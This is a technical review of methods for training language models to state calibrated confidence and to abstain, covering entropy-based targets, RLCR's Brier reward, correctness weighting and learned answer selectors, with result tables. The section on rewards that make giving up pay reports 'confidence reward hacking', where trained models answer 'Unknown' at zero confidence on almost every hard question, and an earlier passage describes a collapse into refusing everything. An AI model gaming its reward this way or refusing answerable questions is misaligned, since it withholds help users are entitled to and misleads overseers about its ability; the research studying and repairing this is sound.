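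They first sample several answers to each question at temperature 1, turn each answer into a vector, and build a matrix of the similarities between all pairs. They scale the matrix so that its eigenvalues λᵢ add up to 1, then compute its von Neumann entropy, a measure that comes from quantum physics:

H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

Semantic entropy is the special case in which similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The group with clusters of 6, 3 and 1 would then have eigenvalues of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the same entropy of 0.90. Allowing values in between helps with partial matches. If five answers are "1998" and five are "1 October 1998", strict clustering puts them in two clusters and gives an entropy of 0.69. If the two wordings instead have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33.

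The second step turns this entropy into a probability by Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve:

u_cal = σ(A × H + B)

Jenane and colleagues choose A and B using held-out questions with known answers, so that u_cal matches how often the model is wrong. The method needs known answers only to fit these two numbers. Platt scaling doesn't change how the questions rank and gives all unanimous questions the same amount of doubt, so it can't separate a repeated error from a repeated right answer. If 15% of unanimous answers are wrong, their target should be near 15%.

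In the third step, the model sees a question and an answer it gave earlier. It writes a sentence or two on why the answer might be right or wrong, then states a probability u that it is wrong. GRPO trains it with the reward

R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − u_cal|)

If the target is 0.30, stating 0.33 earns the maximum of 0.95 and stating 0.50 earns 0.80.

The targets come from the original model, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by making its answers agree, as it can under majority voting. Answering badly can't raise its reward either, because the answers are fixed. Training changes only a small add-on to the model's weights, which the software can switch on after the model has answered.

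This reward needs a graded target, because a target of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one would push the model towards extreme values. For an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong, stating 0.30 gives an average gap of 0.42, while stating 0 gives an average gap of 0.30.

Jenane and colleagues trained on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They compared the result with a model trained in the same way on a Brier reward, which uses the answer key for every training question. They also tested both on GSM8K's maths problems, which neither had trained on:

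| | Calibration error, trivia sets | AUROC, trivia sets | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, number only | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reflection | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration and nearly the same ranking, although the reward itself never used the answer key. But the GSM8K result is less useful for abstention than one would expect from its calibration error. An AUROC of 0.667 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the model gives the wrong one higher confidence about a third of the time, so a confidence cut-off would discard many right answers. The experiment also covers only one model.

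This model needs less computation at use than semantic entropy because it writes one answer and a short reflection, while semantic entropy needs perhaps ten answers per question. Training still requires sampling several answers per question, but it happens only once. With ten samples each, the 18,000 training questions need 180,000 answers, about as many as a sampling-based filter would generate for its first 18,000 user questions. Jenane and colleagues don't report how well the sampled entropy ranked the test answers, so it is unclear how much less accurate the model's estimate is.

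### RLCR: correctness plus a Brier term

RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, trains the answer and the confidence together, and takes both from the answer key. If c is the stated probability of being right, the reward is

- 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer
- −c² for a wrong answer

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

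The reward is closely related to Chow's rule. Tan and colleagues, who compared rewards for stated confidence in July 2026, show that averaging Chow's rule over many thresholds gives a reward that encourages both honesty and accuracy. At a threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and a model with confidence c answers only if t is below c. Giving each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) produces RLCR's reward exactly:

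right: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

Training on this reward therefore prepares the model for every cut-off a user might choose.

On HotpotQA with passages supplied, Damani and colleagues reduced calibration error from 0.37 after ordinary correctness training to 0.03, with almost no loss of accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested the same reward on Qwen2.5-3B. In each cell, the first figure is for correctness training and the second for RLCR's reward:

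| Question set | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% → 66.8% | 0.317 → 0.024 | 0.53 → 0.82 |
| DeepMath | 42.4% → 40.6% | 0.569 → 0.047 | 0.50 → 0.66 |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% → 65.0% | 0.335 → 0.123 | 0.51 → 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, some passages removed | 42.0% → 41.7% | 0.551 → 0.064 | 0.53 → 0.75 |

Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on every set, and calibration improved greatly. Ranking improved much less on ordinary HotpotQA, where the AUROC was 0.58, so a user would gain little from a confidence cut-off. Ranking is easier when passages are removed, probably because the model can detect that evidence is missing.

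### Why correctness should count for more

Che and colleagues propose a similar reward as a repair for the collapse into refusal, with an adjustable weight α on correctness:

r = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR corresponds to α = 1, apart from the constant. They recommend a weight above 1 and used 2 in their experiments.

With α = 0, which leaves the Brier score alone, a model whose accuracy drops from 30% to 10% sees its expected reward rise from 0.79 to 0.91, provided it reports both figures honestly. In general, for a model that reports its true accuracy q, the expected reward changes with accuracy at the rate

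α − 1 + 2q

With α = 0, this rate is negative whenever q is below one half, so the model can increase its reward by getting hard questions wrong and reporting low confidence. With α = 1, the rate is 2q, which is never negative but is zero for a question the model always gets wrong. Going from never being right to being right 10% of the time adds only 0.01 to the reward. With α = 2, the same improvement adds 0.11, which gives the model a stronger incentive to start learning.

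The expected reward also changes with the stated confidence, at the rate 2(q − c), which is largest in size when c is furthest from q. A model that always states a confidence therefore gets a training signal to correct it whenever c differs from q, while a model that refuses almost everything gets little signal to change because it rarely answers.

A developer could easily lose that protection by rewarding accurate confidence only above the threshold for using an answer, such as 90%. Che and colleagues tested such a reward in a simulation by making it constant below the threshold. The learned confidence drifted to the threshold, and the results were never better than with the full Brier score.

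In one simulation, a model trained with refusal as an option ended up refusing every question. When the model was instead trained to report its confidence, and the threshold was applied only after training, it answered 44.2% of questions, close to the ideal 46.9%, and achieved 97% of the best possible score.

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the new reward on the question mixture that had caused the collapse. Over three runs, coverage on questions the model could answer well rose from 47% to 78–81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with Qwen2.5-7B ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

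The rise in coverage shows that the collapse is avoidable, but the Brier scores are weak evidence of good confidence estimates. A model that is right 69% of the time and always reports 69% gets a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. A model that is right 94% of the time and always reports 94% gets 0.06. If accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, the trained models scored about as well as they would have by reporting a constant, and most of the improvement in Brier score came from more accurate answers.

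The models also didn't state their confidence in words. Che and colleagues estimated it with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations after it has read the question. The probe gives one number per question, whichever answer the model then writes. They didn't test stated confidence, and they cite evidence that it tends to track a model's commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is right. RLCR does train stated confidence, so its results are more relevant to a user who sees only text.

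### Rewards that make giving up pay

A model can still write "Unknown" as its answer when refusal is left out of the scoring. Tan and colleagues used a judge model to count such replies from Qwen3-4B. They marked abstentions as wrong, so an abstention received the same score as any other wrong answer with the same stated confidence.

| Reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstained, DeepMath | Abstained, HotpotQA with passages removed |
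|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | ln c | ln(1 − c) | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Brier score | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Log loss plus correctness | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 0.6% | 39.6% |
| Modified log reward | 1 + 0.19 ln c | 0.19 ln(1 − c) | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Tan and colleagues call the failure "confidence reward hacking". Log loss has the same fault as the Brier score, because a wrong answer with a confidence near zero receives almost no penalty, while an honest but uncertain attempt loses reward on average. Tan and colleagues leave open why models abstain instead of giving an arbitrary wrong answer.

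The modified reward makes two changes to log loss. It adds 1 for a right answer, and it multiplies the logarithms by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. The first change isn't enough by itself. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.30 on average from the correctness reward but loses 0.61 from the log terms, for a total of −0.31, so it still scores better by giving up. The same is true whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Scaling down the logarithms reduces the loss in the 30% case to 0.12, for a total of +0.18.

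The number 202 comes from the confidence scale. The model states a whole number from 0 to 100, and the lowest value counts as 1/202, about 0.5%. With the scaled logarithms, the model could increase its reward by lowering its accuracy only at confidences below 1/203, which it can't report.

On DeepMath, adding the correctness reward removed nearly all abstentions, even without scaling. Qwen3-4B reached 79% accuracy there, well above the 65% at which answering starts to earn more reward on average than abstaining. Qwen2.5-3B, which never exceeded 43% on DeepMath with any reward, fell to zero accuracy under the same unscaled reward. This resembles the race that Bottman and Oblomkov describe, in which a model has to become accurate before it stops answering. On the HotpotQA questions with passages removed, Qwen3-4B's accuracy stayed below 45%, and scaling the logarithms cut abstentions from 40%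 to 4%.

The hacking can also be partial. In the last training step of a run with a doubled Brier penalty, Qwen2.5-3B answered "Hog" in two of its eight attempts at one question, with confidences of 60% and 70%. In the other six, it gave replies such as "Unknown" or "No information" with a confidence of 0.

RLCR's reward always favours trying, yet the model trained on it still abstained on 12.5% of the HotpotQA questions, close to the 13.3% before training. Che and colleagues' argument for a higher correctness weight suggests that the reward for trying hard questions may be too small to change this behaviour. On a question with a 10% chance of success, the expected reward for an answer with honestly reported confidence is 0.01 under RLCR, 0.04 under the modified log reward and 0.10 under correctness alone. Abstention was highest under RLCR and lowest under correctness alone. Gemma 4 E2B showed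 the same order, but the differences were tiny, with rates of 1.6%, 1.3% and 0.2%.

Some of these abstentions may be appropriate, since some of the questions lack the passages needed to answer them. With RLCR, Qwen3-4B abstained on 25% of the hardest questions and under 1% of the easiest. The modified log reward gave slightly higher accuracy than RLCR (43.2% against 41.7%) but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.78. A user who plans to apply a confidence cut-off might therefore prefer RLCR.

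### Training the model or selecting its answers

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports an October 2026 experiment that compares learned abstention with leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers. The experiment tests both methods on Qwen3-14B, using 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from Natural Questions.

For learned abstention, the prompt states a threshold τ and the model replies with an answer or "IDK". Reinforcement learning rewards the reply according to Chow's rule. The researchers trained four variants three times each, on 504 questions. The variants differ in how many responses the trainer compares at once, how many thresholds each question appears with, and whether the reward depends on the stated threshold.

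For filtering, the original model always proposes an answer. The simplest filter then prompts the same model to judge whether the answer is correct and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False". Platt scaling, fitted on 500 TriviaQA questions, converts this comparison into a probability that the answer is correct, and the system shows the answer only if that probability is above τ. The learned selector works the same way, except that it uses a copy of the model trained to judge answers. The training data are 8,000 proposed answers to 2,000 questions, with each answer marked right or wrong using the answer key.

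They tested each method at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which the reinforcement learning runs had not used. The table shows each method's average score across the two thresholds. A system that always abstained would score zero.

| | TriviaQA: score | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Natural Questions: score | Coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
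| Best reinforcement learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Simple filter, unscaled | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| Simple filter, Platt-scaled | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector, Platt-scaled | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered 50% more questions than the scaled simple filter and made fewer errors. Its score was 0.018 higher (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026), and the advantage appeared in all three training runs. The extra labels alone don't explain the advantage, because refitting the simple filter's single score on the same 8,000 labels didn't improve the result. The selector must have learned to use information in the question and answer that the original score didn't capture.

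The difference was largest at the strict 85% threshold, where the simple filter showed only two of 2,000 answers because its scaled probabilities almost never went that high. The selector showed 21% of them, and 11% of those were wrong. Even a well-calibrated confidence can be useless to a strict user if it rarely gets far from the average.

The reinforcement learning runs were inconclusive, because the intervals for all three planned comparisons between variants included zero and the direction of the differences changed from run to run. The models also hardly responded to the user's threshold. In the two variants that practised on every training threshold, raising it from 65% to 85% lowered TriviaQA coverage by only about 2 points, while the selector's coverage fell from about 41% to 21%. This may be because the model learns about the threshold only when the sampled responses to a question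 include both answers and abstentions. If all the responses are answers, changing the threshold shifts every reward by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

This isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches in general, because the selector trained on about four times as many questions, and a longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have done well. But each training run took roughly 40 minutes for the selector, compared with two hours for reinforcement learning.

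On Natural Questions, every method scored below zero. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers the selector showed were marked wrong, more than twice the 15% that the threshold allows. Strict grading explains part of this. The researchers reviewed 150 responses across the two question sets and found that 40 of them were right but had been marked wrong. Correcting the grades of the reviewed responses raised the selector's average score on Natural Questions to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from the score for always abstaining.

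Platt scaling probably contributed too, because the researchers fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to Natural Questions. A user's cut-off corresponds to the intended accuracy only if the questions resemble those used for calibration. Refitting takes a few hundred questions with known answers, but the researchers didn't test whether that would be enough.
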